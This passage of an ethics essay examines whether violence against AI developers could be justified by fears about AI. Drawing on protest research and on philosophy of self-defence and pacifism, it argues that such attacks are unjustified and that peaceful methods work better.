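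*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 16 studies with 4,598 participants. Typically, participants read about a real or invented movement that used either violent or non-violent methods, then said how much they supported it. Non-violent movements received modestly more support, by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25). Assuming the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who read about a non-violent movement would be more supportive than one who read about a violent movement about 57 times in 100.

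Orazani and colleagues' meta-analysis counts a strategy as violent if it is meant to harm opponents physically. It classes road-blocking and peaceful occupations as non-violent, so the blockade of OpenAI would also count as non-violent. Results ranged from *d* = 0.04 in one study to 0.43 in another. Many of the experiments also had no control group, so they couldn't show whether non-violence attracts people or violence repels them. The estimate for violence on its own was −0.04 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). These experiments therefore give much stronger support to the claim that peaceful protest helps a cause than to the claim that violence damages it.

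Historical evidence suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and non-violent campaigns of the twentieth century. Orazani and colleagues report their finding that, among campaigns facing a government crackdown, non-violent ones were six times as likely as violent ones to achieve their stated goals. But movements that take up arms may face harsher governments, and would perhaps have failed anyway. Few of these campaigns closely resembled an effort to regulate an industry.

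Some researchers try to get round this problem by using rainfall. Rain keeps protesters at home without otherwise changing anyone's politics, so comparing rainy and dry places can isolate the effect of a protest. *Do Protests Work*, a critical review of the literature, found consistent gains in votes and public support from non-violent protest in studies that mostly used this method. It found much less evidence on violent protest, where the main study is Omar Wasow's, on American protests in the 1960s. According to Commons Library's *Protest Movements*, places with non-violent protests gave more votes to Democrats, as the protesters wanted, while places with violent ones gave more to Republicans.

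Other writers think the question is still open. *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024) calls the evidence inconclusive. Violence attracts media coverage and can make peaceful protesters look better by contrast, but it also makes people fear instability. Some social psychologists think disruptive protest, and occasionally violent protest, can win policy changes from people who resist the cause.

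One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay criticised the experiments more severely. The commenter argued that successful violent groups frighten people into not calling them violent, or into blaming their opponents, and that an experiment that asks people to read a news story can't detect this. The commenter added that few academics would want to write or approve a paper showing that violence works. Another commenter, who had reviewed the literature, was 80 per cent confident that violent protest doesn't work but only 40 per cent confident that it backfires.

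The point about intimidation is fair, since fear does change what people do and participants reading at a computer in a psychology study aren't afraid. But frightened people don't reliably do what an attacker wants. A government that regards AI as vital to national security could respond to attacks by guarding the laboratories and letting them continue in secret. Orazani and colleagues also expected people to tolerate violence less when it happens in their own country and its target isn't the state, as when an American attacks an American company.

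None of these studies measured the effect of trying to kill a particular person, which would presumably repel more people than a riot does. Yudkowsky thinks the public is right, to some extent, to hold such attacks against a movement, since otherwise its leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. He also notes that some supporters of faster AI development taunt campaigners for not being violent, and infers that these supporters expect such violence to help their own side.

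Uncertainty about whether violence would backfire doesn't strengthen the attacker's case. Campaigners don't have to prove that it would, and most of the evidence suggests that peaceful methods are more likely to work.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

The worldwide ban Yudkowsky wants would rest on state force, and he accepts that even tax law ultimately depends on armed officers. He distinguishes lawful from unlawful force by whether people can predict and avoid it. A taxpayer knows who may use force against her and what she has to do to prevent it. Under the law he proposes, Altman, like everyone else on Earth, could avoid force by not building superintelligence.

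An executive who fears private attackers can't count on ending the danger to himself by stopping AI development. He can't find out which strangers are angry with him or what would satisfy them, and if he resigned, some of them might still blame him for what he had already done. This matters a great deal because the purpose of defensive force is to stop a threat.

Another commenter accepted the distinction but denied that it separates states from everyone else. Governments can be arbitrary, and when Parliament fought Charles I, its legitimacy came from following norms that the Crown was violating, not from being part of the state. This seems right, and it means that acting for the state isn't enough to make force legitimate. But it doesn't help a lone attacker, who has no equivalent of the assembly, the body of law that both sides claimed to respect, or the thousands of people who could hold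 Parliament's leaders to account.

A private person's judgement is also unreliable, however intelligent he is, because a moral permission applies to everyone in the same circumstances, and each person has to judge whether he is in them. Suppose the danger from AI doesn't justify killing anyone, and 10,000 people independently consider whether it does, each with a one in 10,000 chance of getting the answer wrong. The chance that at least one of them will kill is about 63 per cent. Courts and legislatures make mistakes too, but others can usually outvote or overrule one person who is wrong.

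The permission would also extend to the other side. In an earlier example, halting a training run delayed a treatment and led to 50,000 more deaths. Someone who believed that figure could attack the regulator, or the campaigners who had demanded the halt, and claim to be defending patients. Each side would see its own violence as defence and the other's as murder, and could appeal only to its own forecast.

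Considerations like these already shape the law of self-defence. Funk (2019), in *Questions of Value*, an Oxford thesis, names the state's monopoly on force and the primacy of the legal process among seven values that should decide when people may use force themselves. He mentions a twentieth-century German case in which other values dominated. The court allowed a farmer to shoot a young fruit thief in the back because "right need never yield to the wrong". The thief was in the wrong, but most people would now say the farmer should have let him go and called the police.

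### If the facts were different

A critic can grant all this and reply that the campaigners are merely lucky that attacks don't work, the courts are open and the evidence favours peaceful protest. On this view, if those facts changed, people who believe in the danger would have to approve of killing. Suppose one person was about to start a machine that would certainly kill everyone, only force could stop him, and the police couldn't arrive in time.

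Most people who aren't pacifists would let a passer-by use force in that case, as they would against a man about to blow up a crowded train. We can accept this conclusion, but it has little bearing on AI. The case is persuasive because it stipulates that the harm is certain and immediate, that one person controls it and that no help is available. A real attacker could not know these things about a frontier developer, and several of them are plainly false. Becoming convinced that the emergency had arrived would not answer the objection about private judgement, which is about how far people should trust such convictions.

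Some philosophers nevertheless want an explanation that doesn't depend on the facts. Perhaps people keep some protection even when they are liable. Hereth notes that a pacifist could accept that attackers forfeit their right not to be killed and still deny that this makes killing them permissible. Jeffrey Reiman similarly holds that some criminals deserve execution but that the state ought not to execute them. Firth and Quong's more modest humanitarian right wouldn't protect the man with the machine, so it also depends on what the alternatives are.

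The state's monopoly on force offers another explanation. John Locke thought that people under a government give up their power to judge and punish wrongs, but may still defend themselves when the law can't prevent the harm in time. This explains why the pedestrian may shoot the driver while a citizen who fears a training run must go to court or to a legislator. It doesn't explain why a killing can be wrong even when an official does it. Hereth imagines Canada going to war with the United States to protect farm animals, and observes that killing Nour would seem no better if a Mountie did it. Similarly, a police officer may not shoot an engineer whom an injunction would stop, because officials may use only necessary and proportionate force.

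Hereth's own answer is a radical pacifism on which a person's liability never justifies harming them. Hereth argues that when we are unsure whether someone has lost a right, we should assume they still have it, and that wrongly killing people, as mistaken militants do, is harder to justify than wrongly letting people die, as mistaken pacifists do. Another of Hereth's objections is that the usual view sets no limit on how many liable people a defender may kill, which is uncomfortable when thousands of people contribute to a technology.

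Pacifism does rule out attacks on developers, but it would also stop the pedestrian from citing the gunman's liability to justify shooting him. Hereth concedes that pacifism would arguably also rule out using liability to justify arrest and imprisonment, and isn't sure whether pacifists could justify them in some other way. An injunction against a racer has little effect unless someone may eventually arrest a person who defies it, so a strict pacifist might have to reject lawful remedies as well as private violence.

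The presumption about uncertain cases is useful even without the pacifism. The pedestrian has no doubt about the gunman, who is in the car with a pistol, so the presumption doesn't stop him from defending himself. Someone who wants to attack an AI engineer doesn't know whether her work will harm anybody, whether her part in it makes her liable, or whether hurting her would make anyone safer. He can't be sure that she has lost her right to life, so he has to treat her as though she still has it.
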